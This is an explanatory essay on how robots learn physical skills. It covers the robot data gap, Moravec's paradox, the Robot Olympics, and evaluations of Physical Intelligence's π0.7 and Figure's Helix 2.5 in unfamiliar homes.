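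The first of these figures is easy to check for text alone. A person reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would take about 90,000 years to read 11 trillion words.

Goldberg adds that, at the current rate of collection, a robot dataset of that size will be ready in 100,000 years. This isn't literally true, because robots can collect data at the same time. A fleet of 100,000 robots running around the clock would need one year. Many robots working together had already gathered the one-year dataset in less than a year.

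Collecting data in parallel costs money. A robot-year is 8,760 hours, so each one costs about $175,000 if the person steering the robot earns $20 an hour. The 100,000 years would cost about $17.5 billion, not counting the robots. A large technology company could pay that if it were confident of the result.

Collecting varied robot data is harder than collecting many hours of it. Factories already use thousands of robots, but a robot that welds the same joint all day keeps producing the same recording. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 robot-years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels. The parcels vary, but the task and surroundings hardly change. A home robot would need recordings from many kitchens, with many kinds of pan.

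The figure of 100,000 years is also a doubtful guide to how much data a robot needs, because it describes how much text and imagery current models consume. An hour of reading and an hour of folding towels are not equivalent amounts of experience, and a vision-language-action model has already learned from the internet what a towel is. People become skilled with their hands in a few years, so the gap reflects the inefficiency of present learning methods as much as the shortage of data. A better method could close part of it without new recordings.

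Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang expect the approach that produced chatbots to give humanoid robots broad practical skills within a few years, according to The Robot Report. Goldberg agrees that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots but doubts it will happen soon. In the meantime, he would combine learned policies with conventional engineering, in which people write separate, testable modules for jobs such as planning a path. Robots built this way can already earn money while collecting data. His examples are Ambi's parcel sorters and Waymo's robot taxis, which call on remote human operators in unfamiliar situations. He was still arguing for this approach, particularly for manipulation, in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

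### Four ways to get more from less

Teleoperation produces the most directly useful data. Each recording includes the exact positions of the robot's joints and video of the scene, so it shows what to do in a form the robot can copy. But every hour of data takes at least an hour of a skilled operator's time, and operators may have to fold the same towel over and over.

Simulation needs no human operator and removes most of the cost. A computer can run many copies of a virtual robot at once, and nothing breaks when one falls over. Goldberg says this works well for flying, walking and even backflips. It works badly for handling objects, because the outcome depends on friction, tiny deformations and exactly where two surfaces meet, all of which are hard to measure and model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A policy that succeeds in simulation can therefore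 fail with real objects.

Videos of people are plentiful and show an enormous range of tasks, but they do not record motor commands or what the fingers felt. Working out precise finger movements from a flat image is an unsolved problem, and touch requires separate datasets. The people in the videos also have different bodies from the robot. Cameras worn on the body help with some of these problems by filming from the wearer's point of view, and companies now collect such video in bulk. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, says in *Introducing Index* that its app takes in 4.9 years of video a day.

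The American company Physical Intelligence tested how much a robot can learn this way in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025). Its researchers took π0.5, a vision-language-action model they had pretrained on many robots, and fine-tuned it on a mixture of robot recordings and video from wearable cameras. They treated the human as one more type of robot, using the position of the hands in space as the actions. In one task, the robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons, while only the human video showed how to sort them by colour. The researchers then tested the robot on the sorting. Across four tasks of this kind, adding the human video roughly doubled performance.

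The benefit of human video emerged only as the robot pretraining grew larger and more diverse. Without human video, performance on the egg task stopped improving once pretraining had used about 60% of the robot data, but with human video it kept improving. The researchers also examined the numbers the network used to represent each image. After little or no pretraining, the numbers for human hands and robot arms formed separate groups, but after varied pretraining the groups overlapped. A network trained on many kinds of robot arm seems to treat a human arm as another kind.

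If this holds more widely, human video makes robot data more valuable but does not replace it. The evidence is a company's own report on four tasks. In the tasks it describes in detail, the video taught the robot where to put things, such as jewellery in the jewellery box, rather than a new way to grip them. Figure claims in *Project Go-Big* that its robot learned from human video, with no robot data, to walk through cluttered homes on commands such as "go to the fridge". Walking to a fridge is a much simpler task than opening a jar, because the policy only has to choose a direction and a speed.

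The fourth approach is to train a model to predict what happens next in ordinary video, and then use it to plan. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which led on the IntPhys 2 test of intuitive physics, works this way. LeCun explains to Manyika that predicting every pixel is hopeless, because a video contains countless details that the earlier frames don't determine. V-JEPA 2 instead has an encoder, which turns images into a shorter list of numbers, and a predictor, which estimates that list for the part of the video it has not seen. Training adjusts both at once, so the designers have to prevent the encoder from giving the same numbers for every image, which would make the predictions perfect but useless.

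To control a robot, engineers train a second predictor, P, that also takes a proposed action. The robot gets a picture of the goal, and the software searches for the action a that minimises

‖P(E(current image), a) − E(goal image)‖,

that is, the action whose predicted result looks most like the goal. The robot makes the movement, takes a new picture and searches again. Meta pretrained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings for the second stage. Robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the data could then pick up objects and put them down elsewhere.

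Sixty-two hours is tiny compared with Goldberg's gap, but picking up and putting down objects is among the simplest things a robot arm does. V-JEPA 2's result on IntPhys 2 counts against LeCun's comparison with children. The system watched a million hours of video, about as much as 60 four-year-olds have seen while awake, yet it did little better than guessing on a test where people did well. Since the system only watched and a child also acts, the result does not settle which of the two differences matters more.

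### Whether evolution counts as pretraining

Natural selection has shaped brains over hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn does not start from random weights as a language model does. Some would count this evolution as training. On that view, a child who learns to talk from 50 million words resembles a pretrained model that needs only some fine-tuning, and the language model's use of data looks less wasteful.

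*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes evolution and childhood as two nested loops. The inner loop is a lifetime of learning. The outer loop, evolution, sets the starting state and the rules for that learning. It even seems to control the order in which we learn things. Babies are short-sighted at first, and their muscles tend to work in groups, so they start with blurrier images and simpler movements.

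Evolution is a poor match for pretraining because little of what it passes on can be stored knowledge. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it could hold at most 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and recording one byte for each would take over 100,000 times as much space. The genome can specify a general wiring plan, some reflexes and drives, and a way of learning, but it cannot list the connections of a trained brain. Evolution also had no chance to prepare people for reading or driving.

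Evolution's role is thus closer to choosing a network's design and training procedure than to training the network on data. The comparison is still useful, because engineers also have to find a design, and evolution took a very long time to find one.

Linguists have long disputed how much the design has to include. Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with constraints specific to language, because the speech they hear is consistent with countless grammars, yet they all arrive at the right one. A language model without such constraints that mastered grammar from about as much language as a child receives would refute him. Bazin and colleagues find that no BabyLM model has done so, but they point out that this does not prove Chomsky right, since a better model might still succeed.

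Comparisons should apply the same rule to people and language models, whether or not they count evolution as experience. If they leave out what people brought to the task, they should also leave out a model's pretraining. With the more favourable harness, GPT-6 Astra completed most levels of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median person. The best models are therefore no longer always less efficient than people at learning something new after pretraining.

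### Learning after deployment

Astra's weights did not change while it played. Continual learning means gaining and keeping new knowledge and skills from experience after deployment, without losing old ones. People do it all their lives. Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models, once deployed, learn "essentially nothing". If conditions change, human experts have to gather new data and train the model again.

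Adjusting a network's weights while it is in use would let it keep learning, but new lessons tend to overwrite old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a network with a single weight that multiplies its input can be trained to turn 2 into 6, which sets the weight to 3. If it is then trained to turn 4 into 20, the weight moves to 5, and an input of 2 now gives 10. A large network has room for both lessons, but training on the new one alone changes weights that the old one depends on. Engineers can mix old examples in with the new, but this makes every update slower and more expensive. They also have to check the data, because the system will otherwise learn from mistakes and from people trying to mislead it.

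The leading systems of 2026 mostly avoid the problem by not changing their weights. They keep notes, search past conversations or save their earlier reasoning, and reread the relevant parts when needed. This was enough for the games of ARC-AGI-3, and it suits facts and plans that can be written down. It is less suited to skills that take thousands of attempts to learn, such as judging how hard to press on a sponge.

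This kind of temporary learning also depends on large-scale pretraining, whereas a child can learn from an example without first encountering billions of words. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models developed the internal mechanisms for learning from examples in their input only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. They had hoped to test BabyLM entries on some tasks by prompting instead of fine-tuning, but concluded that the models had been trained on too little text for that to work reliably.

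Companies such as Waymo and Ambi use recordings from their working robots to improve the next version, but people manage the process. Dupoux and colleagues describe this kind of learning as "outsourced" to human experts. They have not built a machine that manages its own learning, but they propose a roadmap for one. One system would learn by observing, another would learn by acting, and a third would decide when to use each, much as a toddler may experiment with a new toy or watch another child.

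One advantage of outsourced learning over human learning is that Waymo can copy an improved model to its whole fleet, whereas every teenager has to learn to drive separately. For a task that thousands of machines share, it may not matter much that no single machine learns on the job. It matters more in a particular kitchen, where the drawer sticks and the owner wants the good knives kept out of the dishwasher. A robot can store a note about the knives, but if opening the drawer takes a skill that its policy lacks, it will keep having trouble until the next update.

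## Moravec's paradox: why skills that feel easy are hard for machines

Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often do well at tasks people find hard and badly at tasks people find easy. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec made the narrower claim that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

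People now often treat Moravec's paradox as a rule about all tasks and use it to forecast what AI will do next. The forum post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* separates what Moravec probably meant from how people use the term today. The usual example has also changed from seeing and walking to handling objects. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes language models that can solve the hardest mathematics olympiad problems but cannot write down the answer with a pencil.

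Polanyi's paradox is that people can do things they cannot fully explain, whereas Moravec's paradox compares people with machines. Most people can recognise a friend's face or ride a bicycle, for example, but cannot state the rules they follow. The economist David Autor named the paradox in 2014 after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". The two ideas overlap because a programmer cannot write down rules that nobody can state, but they do not cover the same tasks. Polanyi's paradox applies to writing a persuasive paragraph because writers cannot fully explain how they do it. Moravec's paradox does not apply, since few people find such writing effortless and language models now do it well.

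### Three explanations

Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these abilities so far that people use them without effort. Moravec thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and that people were still bad at it. On this view, arithmetic feels hard because brains are poorly suited to it, so a machine does not have to be very good at it to match people.

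In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) argues that for a skill to be hard for machines, it must be evolutionarily old and have made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Communicating well brings an animal little advantage if the rest of its species communicates badly, whereas good eyesight helps whatever the others can do. Erdil thinks evolution mainly improved how the brain learns. Engineers can compensate for that advantage by using more data than any person receives, but he still expects old and valuable skills to be the hardest to match.

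Erdil also explains that people tend to judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. Mathematics looks hard because one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, while seeing and moving look easy because natural selection has made nearly everyone good at them.

Another explanation is that people cannot observe how they perform physical skills, so they cannot write programs for them. Physical Intelligence compares programming a robot to telling someone how to play the violin. Even an expert's instructions are only a starting point, and the student has to practise. Instructions help a robot even less, because a machine that cannot pick anything up cannot follow "first pick up the knife". If this is the main obstacle, hand-written programs should fail at physical skills, but machines that learn from demonstrations should do much better, because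 the demonstrator does not have to explain anything.

The third explanation is a shortage of data. The web holds an enormous amount of text but almost no record of the forces and movements involved in a chore. People rarely explain online how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, partly because readers already know how and partly because it is hard to put into words. If missing data is the problem, a skill should become learnable once recordings of it exist, however long ago it evolved. Recordings of other physical tasks should also reduce the number of recordings needed to learn a new one.

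These explanations are compatible. Evolution may have made physical skills unconscious, which would explain why nobody wrote them down and the web has no record of them. But if missing data is the whole problem, robots should improve as their data accumulates, much as language models did, whereas if brains also have better ways of learning movement, robots will still need far more practice than people.

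### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, challenged robot makers to complete 15 household tasks, which he filmed himself doing. He thought the robots of the time lacked force sensing at the wrist, fine control of the fingers, a sense of touch, and precision better than one to three centimetres. He looked for tasks that required these abilities, which folding a towel does not. Entrants had to submit an uncut, real-time video of a general-purpose robot working on its own and taking no more than ten times as long as Holson had.

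Physical Intelligence published its attempt that December.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold | Physical Intelligence's best medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door | Self-closing pull door | Gold |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt | Silver |
| Tools | Clean a window | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Use a key | Gold |
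| Fingertips | Roll matched socks | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange by hand | Silver |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter | Wash peanut butter off the robot's hand | Wash a greasy pan | Gold |

The company started with π0.6, a vision-language-action model it had pretrained on a wide range of robot tasks. It fine-tuned the model on new recordings for each task, using less than nine hours of data for most of them. On average, the robots succeeded on 52% of attempts and made 72% progress through the tasks. If a success counts as 100% progress, the failed attempts averaged about 42%.

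Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned a standard model that could read text and images but had no robot pretraining. It succeeded at none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress. The model had already learned about pans and sponges from web data, so the comparison suggests that it lacked experience of movement.

This is good evidence for the data explanation. Nobody had to discover the rules for spreading peanut butter or write them down. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. He had also assumed that the key and the peanut butter would require force sensing, but the robots used only cameras. He says a camera near the fingers can show how far the rubber or the bread gives way, which lets the model estimate the force.

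The evidence against the evolutionary explanation is weaker. A person would probably learn to use a dog-waste bag in minutes rather than hours, but only after handling objects since infancy. The test did not compare the robot's total practice with a person's, so brains may still learn movement more efficiently. Robot pretraining could also have helped simply by teaching the model to control a pair of robot arms.

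The results also call for caution because Physical Intelligence ran the test itself, and its business depends on the value of robot pretraining. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in 100 attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid trouble. Holson's ban on cuts prevents misleading editing but not this kind of selection. Physical Intelligence's published averages are more informative than its videos, and the company acknowledges that the policies were often inconsistent.

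Holson told Scientific American that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. Each step towards handling more situations seems to take about ten times as much data. At that rate, a task that took nine hours of recordings would need 90 for the next step and 900 for the one after. Some of his readers also complained that the robots waved a sponge without really cleaning. After these results, Holson set a harder second round in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, where a robot has to remove a large ketchup spill and leave no residue.

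Physical Intelligence's robot was physically unable to do two of the gold-medal tasks. Its gripper was too wide for the sleeve of the dress shirt, and it could not peel the orange without a metal tool. The company did not count the orange as a success, although Scientific American's total of 11 completed tasks appears to include it. The robot also picked the key up from a table, while Holson's original task called for the keys to be dropped into its hand. He still lists that version as unclaimed.

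The data explanation cannot account for every failure, because more data would not have made the gripper fit into the sleeve. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era claimed that its robot had peeled an orange with its hands alone, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). If the claim is true, a different hand overcame the obstacle.

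### Why running came before laundry

Robots have made faster progress at running than at housework. CP24's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026) reports that two humanoid robots in Beijing beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record of 9.58 seconds in August 2026. The winner a year earlier had taken more than 20 seconds. But interest.co.nz reports that no robot can reliably do a whole load of laundry, from carrying the basket to folding and ironing.

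This order fits poorly with the evolutionary explanation. Animals moved around for hundreds of millions of years before any of them had hands, and socks and keys are very recent. If older skills were harder for robots, running should have been harder than laundry.

One reply is that evolution refined the ability to move through unfamiliar places, not to sprint down a marked track. A one-year-old can cross a cluttered room she has never seen before. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that most of the sprinting robots crashed into a padded wall beyond the finish and one caught fire. Rodney Brooks told the magazine that when a robot does one thing well, people assume it is generally competent. He was commenting on a robot that had beaten the human half-marathon record in April, on a course its team had mapped in advance.

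The data explanation fits the order better. Robots can practise running in simulation, but simulation is much less useful for learning to handle objects. Goldberg illustrates why in a talk described by Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* (2024). A robot that pushes a bottle across a table the same way each time will leave it in slightly different places, partly because of microscopic bumps in the surface. People have learned from experience to correct for this. Part of the difficulty is in the task itself and would remain even if people could describe their own movements perfectly.

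### Whether the paradox comes from a choice of examples

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that nobody had ever tested the paradox. Testing it would mean rating how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for AI, then looking for a pattern. The result would depend on the sample. Researchers seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, or tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or deciphering ancient scripts. They prefer tasks on which people and machines differ, such as playing soccer or searching the web.

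A made-up example shows how much the choice of tasks could matter. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 25 are easy for both people and machines, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people and 25 are easy only for machines. Half of the tasks that people find easy are easy for machines, as are half of the tasks that people find hard, so there is no paradox. But if researchers discuss only the 50 tasks on which people and machines differ, every task that is easy for one will be hard for the other.

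Narayanan's objection is convincing against a general rule about all tasks, but weaker against what Moravec wrote. Moravec named particular skills that people had and machines lacked, and that gap was real no matter how many dull tasks fell outside it. Tasks that nobody can do are also irrelevant to whether a machine can match people.

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec was impressed by programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s system that could plan how to stack blocks. Such programs work in closed domains, where someone can specify all the rules, and tend to fail elsewhere. Legal work and scientific research are open domains that require common sense, which is supposed to be easy for people and hard for machines. Narayanan therefore thinks the difference between closed and open domains matters more than the difference between thinking and moving.

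Recent results fit his distinction fairly well. Language models have solved almost all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, which have definite answers, but METR found them weaker on open-ended research tasks. Among physical tasks, running on a track is close to a closed domain, unlike handling a basket of crumpled laundry.

### Skills that stopped being examples

Perception was half of Moravec's original claim, and machines have since mastered much of it. Erdil points out that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at marking every cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Object recognition improved sharply around 2012, when researchers trained deep networks on graphics chips. Narayanan adds that most of the scientific ideas were available before Moravec published his book. Deep learning also succeeded at speech recognition, which had seemed effortless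 for people and very hard for machines.

Seeing and hearing are very old skills, yet machines learned them once engineers had large collections of labelled pictures and transcribed speech, and enough computing power to use them. That supports the data explanation and is a reason not to assume that machines' current trouble with handling objects is permanent.

However, machines cannot yet do everything a young child can do with its eyes. On IntPhys 2, a test of intuitive physics inspired by research on infants, several video models did little better than guessing. Physical Intelligence observes that machine vision still relies largely on captions and labels, which record what people can easily put into words.

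### Predicting what will be automated last

In December 2024, Erdil used the paradox to predict that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and research relatively early, along with software engineering, writing, composing music and some of the work of senior managers. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. The deciding factor was dexterity rather than working in person, since teachers and pharmacists work in person without needing much dexterity.

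So far, the predicted order looks about right for mathematics, programming and manual trades. But the data explanation predicts much the same order, because the web has plenty of code and proofs but few recordings of plumbing. The forecast's success therefore does not show that evolution is the reason.

Erdil also suggests a rough test that does not depend on data. With equal training time, tasks at which the best people far outperform the median person should be automated sooner. Running is a poor fit. Bolt was less than twice as fast as many fit adults, so by this test sprinting should have been automated late, yet robots beat his record before they could do the laundry. Erdil presents the test as only one signal among several.

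Narayanan denies that the paradox has any predictive power. He thinks it gives people false comfort about robots, because a breakthrough could come as suddenly as it did in vision. Holson's experience supports this warning. He knew the field well and chose tasks he believed were beyond its methods, but robots completed most of them about 15 months sooner than he expected. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

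Even if we could correctly forecast what robots can do, we would not know the order in which they will take over jobs. Holson points out that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009 but that he could not buy a ride in one until 2024. Long jobs are another obstacle. According to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), the best robot demonstrations involve tasks that take a person a few minutes, while rebuilding an engine takes hours and requires the worker to keep track of what is already done.

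GPT-6 Astra may also be a counterexample to the data explanation. OpenAI did not design it to control robots, but when connected to a robot arm and its camera, it can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. This suggests that a strong enough general model may need less movement data than the failure of Physical Intelligence's comparison model implied. But painting tolerates small errors better than fitting a key into a lock does, because the bridge is still recognisable if a brushstroke is slightly off.

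Companies are now collecting enough data that it could help test these explanations. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* reports that Maniformer, a Chinese company founded in February 2026, already has more than a million hours of real-world recordings. That is about 114 years of data, compared with the single year in Goldberg's comparison, though much of it comes from people doing housework with handheld grippers rather than directly from robots. If robots trained on data like this can learn a new chore about as quickly as a person, the shortage of recordings was probably the main problem. If they still need hundreds of demonstrations for each new kind of sock, the evolutionary explanation will look stronger.

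## How robots learn physical skills, and how reliably they perform them

The Robot Olympics showed that robots can do many household chores at least some of the time. Doing a chore every time, in any home, is harder and depends largely on correcting movements during the task, which people do so easily that they rarely notice.

### How people control a movement

Nerve signals take time to reach the brain, and the brain takes time to process them. If someone's hand drifts off course while reaching for a cup, roughly a tenth of a second or more passes before they can use sight to correct it. In a tenth of a second, a hand moving at one metre per second travels 10 centimetres. Reflexes through the spinal cord are faster, but they make only simple corrections, such as tightening a suddenly stretched muscle.

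Relying only on delayed signals would make movements unstable. People have the same trouble with an unfamiliar shower. They turn the tap further because the water is still cold, and by the time hot water arrives they have turned it too far.

The brain seems to avoid this by predicting the results of its own commands. When it sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of that command to estimate where the hand will be. It then compares the estimate with the signals that come back from the eyes, skin and muscles. Engineers use the same idea to track aircraft:

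new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction),

where K is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the measurement is more reliable. If the prediction puts the hand 20 cm from where it started, the senses put it at 18 cm and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 19.5 cm. In a dark room, the brain would give less weight to vision and more to its prediction.

These predictions are easiest to notice when they fail. Someone who lifts an empty milk carton that they think is full jerks it upwards, because the brain chose the force in advance. People can hold one palm nearly still while they lift a heavy book off it with the other hand, but the palm jumps if somebody else lifts the book. Damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, often makes people overshoot what they reach for, which suggests that the cerebellum helps with prediction. Neuroscientists still disagree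 about how the brain makes these predictions.

### How a vision-language-action model moves a robot

Robots have a delay too, because a large network takes time to run. π0.7, a vision-language-action model that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, has one way of dealing with this delay. Ai, Amin and colleagues describe the model in *π0.7* as a network of about 5 billion weights in two parts. The larger part began as Google's Gemma 3, a language model that also takes images as input. The smaller part, called the action expert, has 860 million weights and produces the movements.

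The model receives up to four camera views, including one from each wrist, plus some earlier frames, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction. It uses these to produce a sequence of 50 commands. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a sequence usually covers one second of movement. The robot follows the first 15 or 25 commands, then switches to a newly calculated sequence. A simple controller drives each joint towards its commanded position, pushing harder the further away the joint is.

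The model takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds to calculate a new run of movements, depending on how many extra inputs it receives. Meanwhile, the robot keeps following the old run. Ai and colleagues simulate delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training so that the model learns to continue smoothly from movements the robot has already begun.

This solves part of the problem that prediction solves for people. But new camera images affect the movement only when the robot switches runs, every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. If a wet plate starts to slide just after a switch, a person would react sooner than the robot.

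A second network can supply π0.7 with pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. Generating them takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end chips. The pictures show a goal, such as a gripper closed round a fridge handle, whereas the brain's motor predictions estimate what a particular command will do.

Figure controls its robots with neural networks that run at different speeds. Its *Helix* describes a slow network that guides a fast one, which sends commands to the robot's upper body 200 times a second. *Introducing Helix 02* describes an additional learned controller that keeps the whole body stable. Engineers trained this controller on more than 1,000 hours of human motion and by trial and error in simulation, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

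### Learning from good and bad attempts

A vision-language-action model first learns by imitating recorded movements. Training maximises the average of

log π(a | o, C),

where π is the probability that the policy gives to a, the recorded run of movements, o is the recent camera images and joint positions, and C is the instruction and any other context.

Imitation is difficult when there are several good ways to do something. Suppose half the operators reach round a jug on the left and half on the right. A model that outputs the average of their movements will send the robot's arm into the jug.

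π0.7's action expert deals with this through flow matching, a method that starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a movement. During training, engineers mix a recorded movement with random numbers, and the network learns which way to go from the random numbers to the recording. If the recording is 4 and the random number is 1, the mixture halfway between them is 2.5, and the network should learn to output 3, the full distance. In use, π0.7 covers this distance in five steps, which would be 0.6 each here. Different random starts can lead to different movements, so the robot goes left or right of the jug and not through it.

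Imitation also tends to limit a robot to the skill and speed of its operators. To get past that limit, Physical Intelligence first used reinforcement learning, in which a robot practises a task by trial and error, to train separate models for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. According to the company's *π0.7* (2026), it then trained a single model, π0.7, on recordings of this practice. π0.7 matched the separate models' success rates, and Ai and colleagues report that it folded varied laundry and built boxes faster.

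Recordings of practice include slow and failed attempts, which the model should not copy. Each recording therefore has labels for its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and the points where the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, its operators ask for a quality of 5, no mistakes and a speed close to that of the fastest recordings.

Ai and colleagues tested the labels on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the human operators' recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and the whole set. Adding worse recordings could make the model worse when it was trained without labels, but the model trained with labels kept improving. One likely reason is that poor attempts include situations, such as a crumpled sleeve, that never occur in a perfect demonstration.

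### Folding a shirt with an unfamiliar robot

The most direct comparison between π0.7 and people used a pair of UR5e industrial arms. These arms are longer, much heavier and harder to steer precisely than the robots on which Physical Intelligence had recorded laundry folding. The training data for the UR5e included other tasks but no folding.

Ai and colleagues recruited ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had spent an average of 375 hours steering robots. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e before. Each made three attempts by remote control, without a warm-up. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and made 90.9% progress through the task on average, compared with 80% and 85.6% for π0.7.

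π0.7 had not simply replayed the movements in its training data. On the smaller robots, operators often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, the model picked up the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

The result is impressive, but saying the robot "matches human experts" would overstate it. With 30 attempts, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a sizeable difference between the robot and the human operators. The operators' reported rate of 80.6% is also slightly odd, since no whole number of successes out of 30 gives that figure. The shirt started flat on the table, so it didn't need untangling. The operators were steering an awkward machine they had never used for this job. They would probably have improved with an afternoon's practice,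 and they could already fold a shirt far better by hand.

### New skills or old recordings

Physical Intelligence also asked π0.7 to put a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Given just that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task.

A person then coached the robot with spoken steps, such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato", and it did much better. The company used the coaching sessions to train a separate policy to give the steps instead. With that policy, the robot performed about as well as it had with a live coach. Nobody had to steer its arms at any stage.

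Physical Intelligence presents this as a sign of compositional generalization, or combining familiar skills to do something new. The sceptical explanation is that the training data already contained something very similar. The company searched the data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from DROID, a public collection of robot data. It considers them quite different from what its robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID video, a robot arm opens an air fryer and puts a bottle inside, which is almost the same task as putting in a sweet potato.

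The video weakens the claim that the task was new, but it does not show that π0.7 copied it. The arm in the video has a different shape from Physical Intelligence's robot, so the same joint movements would not have worked. If the model had memorized how to load an air fryer, it should have managed without a coach. The robot produced the movements for each step while the coach told it which step came next, which is a useful skill but a narrower one than working out how to use an unfamiliar appliance.

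Other tests in the paper are better evidence against copying. In the training data, the robot always put rubbish in the bin and dirty dishes in a tub. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, π0.7 got much further than earlier models, which tended to repeat what they had seen. It also moved food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on moving it from fridge to microwave, although it needed the pictures of the next goal to do this well.

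The researchers also retrained the model without the most varied fifth of the robot data. It did much worse on short, unfamiliar tasks than a model trained without a random fifth. This fits the idea that variety teaches skills the model can recombine. But it also fits the sceptical explanation, because the most varied data are the most likely to contain a near-copy of an unusual task. A more decisive test would be to retrain the model without any recordings of an air fryer and see whether coaching still works.

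Ai and colleagues concede that they cannot be sure which tasks are truly new to a model trained on so much data. They argue that this makes little practical difference, since a user only wants the robot to do what it is told. That is fair for common household tasks, which a large dataset will probably cover in some form, but whether a task is new matters more for rare jobs, such as freeing a jammed part in an old boiler. Unfamiliarity also lowers the success rate. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has trained on, but 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

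### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested humanoid robots running its Helix 2.5 model in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where the company had never collected data. The chores were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed.

The company set strict rules, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). To tidy the room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, within one minute each. A folded towel had to have its four corners within an inch of one another. On the bed, the pillows and both upper corners of the duvet had to reach the top third, and the cover had to be smooth. The company gave no partial credit, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety.

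In a blind evaluation, Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Figure compared it with a model that had the same design and the same training on the three chores, but no pretraining on Index, the company's collection of video of people doing everyday tasks. That model succeeded 9% of the time, or 8.3% according to the Russian columnist Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*.

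The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had already fine-tuned the model on each chore in other places, as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains. Figure therefore uses "zero-shot" more narrowly than Physical Intelligence did in the air-fryer test, where the task itself was supposed to be new. However, Figure's test covers far more homes, and its robots have to walk and keep their balance while they work.

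The comparison shows that pretraining on human video helped a great deal, since it was the only difference between the two models. But the weaker model began with random weights, so the result does not establish that human video is better than the usual starting point. Most vision-language-action models, including Figure's previous one, begin as a language model that takes images as input. A comparison with a model of that kind on the same 30 homes would be more informative.

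Figure compared Helix 2.5 with its predecessor, Helix 02, on one chore. Helix 02 had trained on data from the place where Figure tested it. Helix 2.5 was tested in unfamiliar homes and matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much data for the chore. If this holds for other chores, a company would not have to record new data in every customer's home.

The company also trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movements by a predictable amount. Figure used results from the smaller models to forecast the largest model's error to four decimal places. But the trend covers only three doublings, and we cannot infer from a lower prediction error how many more beds the robot will make.

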